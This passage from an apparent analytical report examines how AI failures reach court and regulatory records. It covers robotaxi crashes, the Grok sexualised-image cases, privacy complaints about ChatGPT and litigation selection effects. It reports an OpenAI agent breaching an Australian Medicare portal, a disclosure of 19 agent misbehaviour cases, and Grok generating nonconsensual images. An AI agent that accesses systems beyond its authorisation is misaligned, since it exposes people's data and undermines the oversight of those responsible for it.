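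Comparing companies is also difficult. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that companies do not have to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel. Some manufacturers receive crash data from their cars almost immediately, while others may learn of a crash only if the owner contacts them. A company that collects better data can therefore appear more dangerous.

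Teoh and his colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, counted 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars that someone might have reported to the police, and 41 for its former rival Cruise. Waymo had driven about 50 million driverless miles. Cruise did not publish the mileage needed to calculate its crash rate, which would be higher than Waymo's if it had driven fewer than 32 million driverless miles.

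### Cruise and the dragged pedestrian

The order also relies on companies to describe their own crashes honestly. Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, failed to do so in October 2023.

On the night of October 2, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman with a Nissan, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and fled. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the engineering firm Exponent found that the robotaxi had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the Nissan. It slowed only slightly before hitting her. She then fell out of view of its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and the car ran over her with its left wheel before stopping.

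The car misclassified this frontal collision as a side impact. It then pulled over to the curb at 7.7 miles per hour, dragging the woman underneath it for about 20 feet (Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*). The misclassification was a failure of the driving system's perception, but the product's design was also weak. Even with the misclassification, the car would not have dragged her if it had been designed to stay put until someone had located her.

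More than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman before the company briefed regulators the next day, according to an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting press reports that their car had hit the woman first. In a video call with NHTSA, employees described the crash without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video of the crash, but the part showing the dragging did not play.

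That afternoon Cruise filed its one-day report, which again left out the dragging, although it had to describe what happened after the crash. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day, but its ten-day report did not correct the written account.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24. The department said Cruise had shown it a video that ended before the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm working for Cruise and General Motors, concluded that Cruise had probably played the full video, or tried to, but a forensic review could not establish which version the department saw. This remains uncertain because the firm was working for the companies and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but no regulators.

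The false report to NHTSA is much better established, because Cruise admitted it. In November 2024 the company accepted a $500,000 criminal fine and a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets prosecutors revive the charge if Cruise breaks the terms within three years (U.S. Department of Justice, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). NHTSA had already imposed a $1.5 million penalty in a consent order that also required a plan for better crash reporting (CarPro). California's utilities commission, which regulates robotaxi services, settled with Cruise for $112,500 (Transport Topics, *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*).

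Cruise made all three payments because of what it told regulators or failed to tell them. A database that classified the case by its fines would record the company's dishonesty but omit the software's misreading of the collision, which Cruise addressed separately through a recall.

### The verdict against Tesla

A crash in a Level 2 car can involve failures by both the driver and the system. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that he bent down to look for a dropped phone and drove through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

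Angulo and the Benavides family argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, did too little to keep them attentive, and failed to warn them properly. Tesla blamed McGee, who had overridden the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share is about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (Hanson Bridgett, 2025) gives Tesla's total as $243 million. More than four-fifths of that is punitive, so it is a poor measure of how much Autopilot contributed to the crash.

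In February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict, holding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the case as pending in August 2026. The Chamber, a business lobby that supports Tesla, argues that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) has also filed a brief for Tesla, which attacks the punitive damages. If the appeals court reduced only these damages, the jury's division of fault would still stand.

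*Benavides* is better evidence than the lawsuits over chatbots and suicide because jurors heard both sides before deciding. But the jurors did not have to explain which change to Autopilot would have prevented the crash. The verdict also concerns one crash involving 2019 software, so it cannot show how often Autopilot fails.

### Waymo's recall over school buses

A recall can be more specific about the error. When a manufacturer or NHTSA decides that a vehicle has a safety defect, the manufacturer must identify the defect and the affected vehicles, and repair those vehicles for free. For a robotaxi fleet, the repair may be only a software update.

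American drivers generally must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report that a Waymo car in Georgia had failed to remain stopped for such a bus (Michigan Public (2025)). Further reports came from Texas, where the Austin school district knew of 20 illegal passes that school year, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026).

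In December, Waymo announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles with software released from August 20 until just before November 5, 2025. The software could let a car pass a stopped school bus even when its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, every vehicle had new software by November 17, before Waymo announced the recall. Campus Safety Magazine nevertheless writes that the recall removed the robotaxis from the road.

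The recall is good evidence that particular versions of the software repeatedly made an error, but weaker evidence that the update fixed it. Waymo said it believed the fix was sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Testing whether the fix worked would require counting illegal passes after November 17 and comparing them with the number of stopped buses the cars met.

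Compulsory crash reports can miss dangerous driving until it injures someone. The standing order did not require Waymo to report passing a school bus without hitting anyone, because that is not a crash. NHTSA acted on a media report instead.

### More crashes at a lower rate

Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can calculate a crash rate. The IIHS team compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, leaving out freeways.

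| Year | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human drivers' crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 9.12 million | 16 | 1.75 | 4.09 |
| 2024 | 39.99 million | 47 | 1.18 | 4.02 |

The number of crashes nearly tripled, but the mileage more than quadrupled, so the crash rate fell by a third. With only 16 crashes in the first year, that fall could easily be due to chance. The gap between Waymo and human drivers is much more certain. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers.

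Waymo supplied the mileage, but an error in it is unlikely to explain the result, because Waymo's 64 crashes would match the human rate only if it had driven about 16 million miles instead of 50 million. A more serious weakness is that the researchers judged which crashes people would report, although they included doubtful cases in Waymo's total. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so Waymo may be safer than the average driver but no safer than a careful one.

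Waymo's own latest figures run through June 2026. Over 271.3 million driverless miles, its cars were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. The human benchmark comes from police reports in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo raises it to account for the roughly one-third of injury crashes that nobody reports, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

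An earlier version of Waymo's page gave a rate of 0.71 injury crashes per million miles over 220.6 million miles through March. Waymo's percentages imply that the total rose from about 156 injury crashes to about 183 over the next three months, while the rate fell. But the human benchmark also fell, from 3.91 to 3.77, so most of the improvement may come from Waymo driving more in places where people also crash less.

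The IIHS team estimated that human drivers have about 1.5 injury crashes per million miles, less than half of Waymo's estimate for them. The team did not correct for unreported crashes, and it averaged over whole urban areas, including quieter suburbs. It also counted fewer injury crashes for Waymo, 0.28 per million miles, because it left out those that people would probably not have reported. Waymo's advantage is therefore about the same in both comparisons, 81% and 82%. Comparing Waymo's own rate of 0.67 with the IIHS's human rate would reduce the advantage to about 55%, but that would count minor injuries for Waymo that are missing from the human figure.

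Part of the advantage is unrelated to driving, because nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS's 64 crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure.

Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. The IIHS found no fatal robotaxi crashes through 2024, but at the human rate Waymo would have had only about one in 50 million miles. Serious injuries now provide better evidence. Waymo's figures through June 2026 imply three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. The three could be an undercount because Waymo classes a crash as "unknown" until it obtains the police report.

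## Investigations of general-purpose AI developers

A robotaxi has one task, so NHTSA can count its crashes as failures. People use chatbots such as ChatGPT and xAI's Grok for almost anything, and no regulator has a general definition of failure for them. Regulators have instead applied laws on social media, privacy and consumer protection, each of which covers only part of what went wrong.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

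*States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI* (Rankin, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which the state of Virginia says xAI opened Grok's image generation and editing tools to all users in December 2025. xAI, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, and the social network X are both part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. On X, a user could give Grok a photo of a real person and a short instruction, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. Many users had it undress women, and some had it undress children.

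Unlike a chatbot that mistakenly invents a court case, Grok did what its users asked, and it failed because no safeguard stopped it. A developer can train a model to refuse such requests, and can filter both the requests and the finished pictures. The developer can also decide whether to let people edit strangers' photos at all on a network where the results spread immediately.

The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites an estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that users made and spread at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Neither estimate comes from a regulator. Vergnolle's comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that examined a random sample of 20,000 images out of about 4.6 million.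 It found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, about 0.5% of the sample, and scaled that up. Sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, so "at least" is too strong. A sexualised image of a child may also fall short of the legal definition of abuse material. Even so, 19,000 such images would be a very large number for 11 days of use.

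### Ofcom and the European Commission investigate X

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, has been investigating X, the social network, since 12 January 2026, but it is not investigating xAI, which develops Grok. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that this is because of the scope of the Online Safety Act, which covers material that users share with each other, search results and pornography. A picture that a chatbot makes for one person without searching the web is generally outside the Act unless it is pornographic, in which case the provider must keep children from seeing it. The same picture from the same model could therefore fall under the Act if Grok posted it on X, but be largely outside it if someone made it in Grok's separate app.

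The legal question is whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal images, protected users from them and removed them quickly. Britain's data protection regulator has opened its own investigation, which does include xAI, into whether Grok had adequate safeguards.

Ofcom planned to test X and Grok in February and March, using accounts and devices that it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert. The results could be much better evidence than press reports. But by October Ofcom had described only one defect, which was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) states that some accounts could see pornography behind an age gate without proving that their owners were adults. X fixed this defect at once.

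Ofcom then set aside the question of whether X had met its duties to protect children from harmful content, so that it could concentrate on illegal content. The case was still open in early December. If X loses, it could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In May, X gave Ofcom commitments on hate and terror content, but these did not settle the Grok case.

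The European Commission opened its case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks from their services. The Commission is investigating whether X assessed and reduced the risks from Grok, and whether it sent the Commission a risk report before adding the new functions. The Commission wrote in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that the risks "seem to have materialised", a preliminary view it formed before X had answered the case.

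Some of the evidence is in X's three annual risk reports, which are public. Vergnolle read them and found that none assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child abuse material on X as a "low risk item". It is harder to say whether X broke the law by leaving Grok out, because that depends on whether Grok is part of X's service or a related system. Vergnolle argues that it must be one or the other, and she was still waiting for the Commission's answer in December 2026. The Commission had fined X €120 million a year earlier for other matters, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026).

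### A Dutch injunction and two state lawsuits

The firmest ruling on Grok came from a private lawsuit. Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that combats online sexual abuse, sued with a victims' fund because it thought regulators were moving too slowly (Jahangir, 2026, *Dutch court orders X, Grok to stop AI-generated sexual abuse content*). xAI told the Amsterdam District Court that it had taken measures against nonconsensual nude images. But Offlimits had used Grok to produce a video of a nude person shortly before the hearing, and the court rejected xAI's argument (Al Jazeera, *Dutch court bans xAI's Grok from generating nonconsensual nude images*).

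On 26 March the court banned xAI and X from undressing people in images without their explicit permission. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the ban protects Dutch residents and carries a penalty of €100,000 for each day of noncompliance, up to €10 million.

Offlimits made the video after xAI said it had acted, so it is better evidence about xAI's fix than any count of the January images. But one video can't show how often the new safeguards failed. The court decided the case in summary proceedings, where a judge assesses the facts only provisionally. The Record's *Dutch court threatens xAI with fines over Grok's nonconsensual nude images* reports that the judge ruled against xAI because its efforts "may not have gone far enough".

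On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued X, SpaceX and the renamed xAI under state consumer protection laws. The states allege that the companies left out safeguards that most competitors use and misled the public about the safeguards they had. According to Rankin, Virginia says people could still make such images in Grok's app and on its website after X announced restrictions in January. Virginia also says that limiting the tool to paying users "simply made that generation profitable". Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026) accuses the companies of promoting Grok and X as safe while knowingly omitting necessary safeguards.

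Both complaints rely heavily on news reports, and the two states worked together, so the second suit adds little independent evidence. The strongest evidence in Virginia's complaint is the standing instructions for Grok, which xAI itself had published. Virginia says xAI told Grok to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that a person is underage. If the quotations are accurate, they show what xAI told Grok to do, but not how much those instructions contributed to the images.

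Virginia also cites Grok's "spicy mode", which it says xAI built to produce nudity. But a company can offer nude images of fictional adults and still block those of real people. xAI blames "bad actors" who found ways to misuse the tool, and says it promptly tightened its protections. Vergnolle points instead to the size of Grok's safety team, which had only two or three people for most of 2025, according to press reports of internal documents.

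Testing Grok directly against other companies' image tools would help to decide whether its safeguards were unusually weak. Outsiders cannot run the most important part of that test, because making sexual images of children is a crime in most countries, even for research. The states may not need the comparison, because they can win by proving that the companies' claims about safeguards were misleading, as in the FTC's cases against sellers of AI products. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, so the total will depend heavily on what the court counts as one violation.

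Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that make child abuse material or that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies to the image generator itself, whereas the British and European investigations of X reach the generator only through the platform. It took effect nearly a year after the flood of Grok images, too late to punish anyone for them. By early December, regulators seem to have issued no fines under any part of the AI Act.

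### Italy's fine on OpenAI

Data protection law applies directly to developers, but legislators were thinking of organisations that keep files on people when they wrote it. In March 2023 the Italian data protection authority, which later fined the maker of Replika, temporarily blocked ChatGPT in Italy. One reason was that ChatGPT's statements about people were not always accurate. Before lifting the block, the authority told OpenAI to let people request that false information about themselves be corrected, or deleted if correction proved technically impossible.

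In December 2024 Italy's data protection authority announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. By then, the case no longer centred on false statements by ChatGPT. The authority found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying a proper legal basis, had not been open enough about this, had no adequate age checks, and had failed to notify it of a data breach in March 2023. The authority also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the period concerned, and appealed.

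A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. The case is therefore no longer evidence that OpenAI broke Italian privacy law, and lists of AI fines that still include the €15 million are out of date. Whether the authority's factual findings still stand depends on why the court annulled the fine. An annulment over a missed deadline or a lack of jurisdiction would leave them untested, while a ruling on the merits could contradict them. The data breach is not in doubt, because OpenAI disclosed it publicly at the time.

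### Complaints about invented facts

EU law requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors. The Austrian privacy group noyb has cited this rule in two complaints about ChatGPT. In the first, from April 2024, a public figure objected that ChatGPT kept getting their date of birth wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and could only stop ChatGPT from giving it by blocking all information about the person.

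The second, more serious complaint dates from March 2025. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison. None of this had happened, but the answer correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. Someone who recognised those details would have had more reason to believe the rest.

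A language model has no separate entry for each person where a developer could correct a wrong date. The developer can instead filter answers about a name, which hides the error without removing its cause, or let the model search the web before answering. OpenAI had added web search to ChatGPT by the time of Holmen's complaint, and noyb acknowledged that ChatGPT no longer called him a murderer. But noyb argued that the false information might still be inside the model.

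Both complaints are allegations, though the saved chats are good evidence that ChatGPT gave those answers. Regulators still have to decide what counts as a reasonable step when a developer cannot correct individual facts in a model. If a filter or a web search is enough, a developer could comply while the model continues to produce false statements about people who haven't complained.

### An OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal

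An AI agent acts through other software, so it can do harm even if nobody reads or believes what it writes. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Nobody told the Australian government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

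The prime minister's statement is a political judgement, and the government had more reason to play down the damage to its own portal than to exaggerate it. No one disputes that an OpenAI agent got into the portal, but it is less clear where the failure lay. The model may have exceeded a limit on its task, the people who set the task may have given it too much access, or the software meant to contain it may have had a gap. The three-month delay could mean that OpenAI's monitoring was too weak to detect the breach for most of that time, or that OpenAI knew in June and chose to wait.

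Under Australian criminal law, a person who gains unauthorised access to restricted data commits an offence only if they intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. An AI agent is not a legal person, and it is possible that no employee intended the breach. Prosecutors would then have to attribute intent and knowledge to the company, which is hard if its staff did not expect the breach. This may be one reason the government's first response was to plan new rules.

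Much of what the public knows about such incidents comes from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by 16 October the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. OpenAI has the logs, so it can describe what its agents did better than anyone else can, and it has little reason to invent embarrassing incidents. But it decides which cases to publish and how to explain them, and outsiders cannot check either choice. The 19 cases also do not show that OpenAI's agents are worse than those of a company that has published nothing.

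### The FTC's subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI

In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency began investigating in the summer and reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

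Subpoenas show what the agency wants to know, so these do not establish a failure by either company. Even proof of a safety incident would not be enough for a case, because the FTC has no general power to punish unsafe AI. It would also have to prove unfairness or deception, such as a company overstating the strength of its safeguards.

Anthropic said that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to how it designs its models. A company can say this without admitting wrongdoing, since answering the demands is expensive even if the FTC finds nothing. The documents could still be valuable evidence, because they may include unpublished internal accounts of incidents. The FTC normally keeps such material confidential unless it brings a case, and many investigations end without one. It sent OpenAI a similar demand in 2023, with questions about ChatGPT's false statements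 about real people, and had filed no complaint by the end of 2025.

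## Which failures reach the record

When the FTC ends an investigation without bringing a case, almost nothing about it becomes public, whatever the agency found. Most AI failures leave even less of a public record. A person wrongly refused a job or a benefit may never suspect that a computer program was involved, and one who does may have no legal claim, no money for a lawyer and no way to examine the program. Some kinds of failure are far more likely than others to be recorded despite these obstacles, so the number of records of each kind is a poor guide to how often it happens.

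### Eight steps from a failure to a listed decision

Before a failure can appear in a list of court decisions, eight things generally have to happen in order:

1. Someone notices the harm.
2. They attribute it to an AI system.
3. The law gives someone a claim over that kind of harm.
4. That person can afford to pursue the claim.
5. They obtain enough evidence.
6. The dispute neither settles nor goes to arbitration, where a private decision-maker rules, usually in confidence.
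7. A judge or tribunal gives reasons in writing.
8. Whoever compiles the list finds the decision.

Let p₁ be the chance of passing the first step, and let each later p be the chance of passing that step among the failures that have passed all the earlier ones. Then

chance of appearing = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × … × p₈

Other kinds of record go through fewer steps. A complaint is public as soon as the plaintiff files it, so it can skip steps 5 to 7. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar series of six filters for databases built from news reports, and notes that the biases at each stage multiply.

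Multiplication can turn moderate differences at each step into a very large difference at the end. The following example merges the eight steps into four, and all its numbers are invented.

| | Wrong eligibility scores | Fake citations |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 10,000 | 500 |
| Someone notices and blames AI | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| A claim exists and someone can pursue it | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Evidence, no settlement, written decision | 0.1 | 0.9 |
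| A database picks it up | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Records | 5 | about 194 |

Wrong scores are 20 times as common as fake citations, but the fake citations produce 39 times as many records. Comparing the records directly would therefore misjudge the relative frequency of the two failures by a factor of nearly 780. Even if the scoring system produced ten times as many wrong scores, they would lead to only 50 records, about a quarter as many as the fake citations.

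The steps are not independent, because the same people tend to pass several of them. Suppose one victim in ten is well off and has an 80% chance of affording a lawyer and, separately, an 80% chance of obtaining the evidence. For everyone else, each chance is 2%. Then 6.4% of victims pass both steps, and nearly all of them are well off. Multiplying the average pass rates, which are 9.8% for each step, would give just under 1%. Records can therefore misrepresent who suffers from a failure as well as how common it is.

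### Harm that nobody notices, or that gives nobody a claim

Anyone can detect a fake citation by looking it up, but people can rarely tell from a score alone that it is wrong. iTutorGroup's alleged age rule was discovered only because a rejected applicant reapplied with a different birth date, which few people would think of doing.

Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to include sudden, novel harms that are plainly due to AI and affect well-resourced, English-speaking people. One example is a fatal autonomous vehicle crash. They consider a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English far less likely to be included. This ranking is a judgement, since nobody has measured how likely each kind of harm is to be included.

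One rough estimate is that in 2025 chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in about 4 million conversations with American users. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for that year, and only six of those described individual people. The estimate extends OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot, so it could be far off. Even if it were a hundred times too high, nearly all such conversations would be missing from the database. Most of them presumably led to no injury, which is one reason nobody reported them.

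People may notice a failure and still have no legal claim. A negligence plaintiff generally has to show actual harm, not just a near miss. When Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses without hitting anyone, no child had an injury to sue over. Proving discrimination can also be hard. Since *Washington v. Davis* (1976), anyone suing a US government body under the constitutional guarantee of equal protection has had to prove that it meant to discriminate, which is difficult when software produces the unequal results. Employment law, by contrast, allows claims based on unequal effects alone, such as Derek Mobley's suit against Workday.

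Some harms fall on society as a whole. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of changes to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. The outlets could at least try to sue over lost revenue, but their readers could not sue over the loss of a news source.

The same study offers indirect evidence that such harms rarely lead to legal trouble. Companies listed in the United States must tell investors about important risks, including lawsuits and fines. Allmendinger and colleagues compared these filings with 1,901 AI incidents. The filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as false information or security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. This is consistent with the idea that nobody can make companies pay for harms to society. But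 the team could not observe the costs themselves, so companies may have faced some of these risks without disclosing them.

Companies seldom do the noticing for the public either. They reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents themselves, or 1.7%.

### Federal opinions compared with an incident database

If the filters are strong, the mix of failures in court opinions should differ from the mix in other sources. Yu, Hutson and colleagues tested this by sorting their 559 federal opinions by topic.

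| Topic | Opinions |
|---|---|
| AI used in litigation, including fake citations | 217 |
| Intellectual property | 135 |
| Consumer protection | 86 |
| Data protection | 43 |
| Harmful conduct, such as negligence | 38 |
| Discrimination and bias | 22 |
| Anti-competitive conduct | 18 |

In the AI Incident Database, by contrast, they counted 147 entries about discrimination or unequal performance across groups, 14.9% of the entries in their comparison. The 22 opinions are 3.9% of the total, or 6.4% if the opinions about AI in litigation are left out. Discrimination therefore has a share two to four times as large in the database as in the opinions. (The paper prints 4.69%, which rests on a total of 469 opinions. That total is correct only if the first category contains 127 opinions instead of 217, so the counts are safer than the percentages.)

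Intellectual property shows the opposite imbalance, with 135 opinions and only two database entries in the nearest category. Owners of patents and copyrights have clear claims under existing statutes, and many can afford to pursue them. By the paper's figures, companies were suing over intellectual property in 81 opinions, nearly four times the number of opinions in discrimination suits by plaintiffs of any kind. But the filters can't explain the whole imbalance, because an incident database collects harms, and its editors would not normally count a patent dispute between two software companies as one.

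The search method may also partly explain the shortage of discrimination opinions. Yu, Hutson and colleagues searched the first ten pages of each opinion for "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". They could have missed opinions that call the same software an "algorithm" or an "automated decision system", which are common names for programs that screen applicants or benefit claims. The collection includes one opinion about Michigan's MiDAS, possibly only because the judge remarked that the system was not a marvel of artificial intelligence. The collection also leaves out state courts, where Grant Bauserman won the right to seek damages over MiDAS.

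GPT-5 assigned most of the topics. Its labels agreed well with those of human coders on a sample of 50 opinions, but a random sample of that size would contain only about two on discrimination, too few to show whether the model identifies them reliably. The paper also counts opinions rather than lawsuits, so a long lawsuit can be counted several times.

The comparison is good evidence that courts and news-based databases select different failures. It is much weaker evidence that too few cases of discrimination reach the courts, because the database is not a fair sample either.

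### Evidence in the developer's hands

A plaintiff with a recognised claim still needs proof, which the developer often holds. Cen and colleagues describe a "Catch-22" in which a court wants to know why the plaintiff needs access to a system, but the plaintiff often cannot explain why without first seeing inside it.

Cen and colleagues' best evidence comes from criminal cases involving TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA from several people mixed in one sample. It calculates how much more probable the DNA result is if the suspect contributed to the sample than if they did not. The researchers found 24 proceedings in which the two sides fought over access to the program's source code, and courts refused to order access in 21 of them.

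In one refusal, *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeals court reasoned that the defence could already learn the program's method from patents and published articles. But a description of the method cannot reveal programming mistakes. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered access to the code, partly because an audit of FST, another DNA program based on the same general approach, had found that its code discarded some of the data, which could make a suspect look more likely to be guilty. The auditors had FST's code only because a federal judge had ordered its release in an earlier case. The New Jersey judges also noted that TrueAllele's developer had written six of the seven studies offered as proof that it worked.

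The 21 refusals make it unlikely that a mistake in TrueAllele's code would reach the record, but they are not evidence that TrueAllele makes mistakes. The three orders granting access are among the more recent decisions, so courts may be changing their approach.

Civil plaintiffs also have trouble obtaining evidence. In *Mobley*, the plaintiffs asked for the data Workday had used to check one of its screening tools for bias. Workday replied that the tool was "an algorithm, not a model", so there was no such data. The plaintiffs pointed to a fact sheet in which Workday said it had run statistical tests for bias on that tool. According to Cen and colleagues, the court accepted Workday's answer without further inquiry. The plaintiffs also need records of who applied and who advanced. Workday says these belong to the employers, while the employers have told the plaintiffs to ask Workday.

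Sometimes the evidence no longer exists. Canadian visa officers use a spreadsheet tool called Chinook to process applications, and the immigration department deleted its output every day. In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), a judge doubted that this was best practice but did not order the department to stop.

Searching a developer's records costs money even when the developer grants access. In their copyright suit against OpenAI, lawyers for *The New York Times* and other newspapers spent more than 150 hours searching the company's training data on machines it had set up for them. Much of that work became unusable when someone erased search results from one machine, and the two sides blamed each other. Unlike a large newspaper, a rejected job applicant usually cannot afford to do such work twice. Class actions let people share the cost if their cases have enough in common. State Farm, an insurer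 accused of scrutinising Black homeowners' claims more closely, argues that its employees decide each claim individually. If the court agrees, the homeowners may have to sue one by one.

Cen and colleagues drew most of their cases from a casebook, the news and cases they already knew, because rulings on access are often hard to find in court files. Their examples show how the barriers work but not how common they are. The TrueAllele count is more systematic, though it covers only one product.

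### Why clear cases tend to settle

When a court does order disclosure and the documents reveal an obvious flaw, Cen and colleagues report, the company often settles. The economists' standard account of such choices is *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) by George Priest and Benjamin Klein. In a simplified form, the two sides go to trial only if

(P − D) × J > C

where P is the plaintiff's own estimate of the chance of winning, D is the defendant's estimate of the same chance, J is the likely award and C is what a trial would cost both sides together.

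Suppose a family suing a company could win $100,000, and a trial would cost each side $20,000. The family thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, so it expects to net $40,000 from a trial. The company thinks the family's chance is 50%, so it expects a trial to cost it $70,000. Any settlement between those two sums leaves both better off. They would go to trial only if the family's estimate were more than 40 percentage points above the company's.

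Such a gap between the two sides' expectations is unlikely in a clear case, because small misjudgements of the evidence hardly change the expected result. If the facts lie close to the legal dividing line, the same misjudgement can turn a probable win into a probable loss, and the two sides may disagree enough to go to trial. Tried cases therefore tend to be the doubtful ones. Priest and Klein showed that as the parties' estimates become more accurate and fewer cases reach trial, plaintiffs' share of wins at trial approaches half, whether most of the original claims were strong or weak.

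That result assumes that both sides have the same amount at stake and judge the case equally well. Suits against AI developers often break both assumptions. The developer has the logs and test results, and a loss could encourage hundreds of other plaintiffs to sue. So it has good reason to settle the cases it expects to lose and fight the ones it expects to win, which would push plaintiffs' share of wins below half. Steven Shavell (1996) proved that when one side has private information, any share of wins is possible. OpenAI's victory in *Walters* and Character.AI's settlement with Megan Garcia fit this pattern, but Tesla took *Benavides* to trial and lost $243 million.

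The theory also helps explain why *Moffatt* produced a decision even though Air Canada had admitted that its chatbot's words were misleading. C was very small because the case was in an online tribunal and Moffatt had no lawyer, so even a slight disagreement about the law was enough to produce a decision.

Sanctions for fake citations work differently because the judge can start the process. A lawyer cannot settle with the judge to end an order to show cause, so an obvious violation leads to a published decision more reliably than a doubtful one. Settlement between the parties still has a small effect, because under Rule 11 a judge acting without a party's motion may not impose a fine if the parties settled before the order to show cause. A lawyer who withdraws a bad brief within 21 days of an opponent's warning may also leave no record of the violation.

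As a result, sanction orders overrepresent clear cases, and civil judgments overrepresent doubtful ones. Someone who read both might conclude that fake citations are easy to prove and that harm from chatbots is always debatable, even if many of the settled suits were as clear as the fake-citation cases.

### What regulators pursue and publish

A regulator does not need a victim who can afford a lawyer, but it can act only within its jurisdiction, which is why Ofcom is investigating X, but not xAI, over Grok's images. A regulator's priorities can also change with its leadership, as when the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr.

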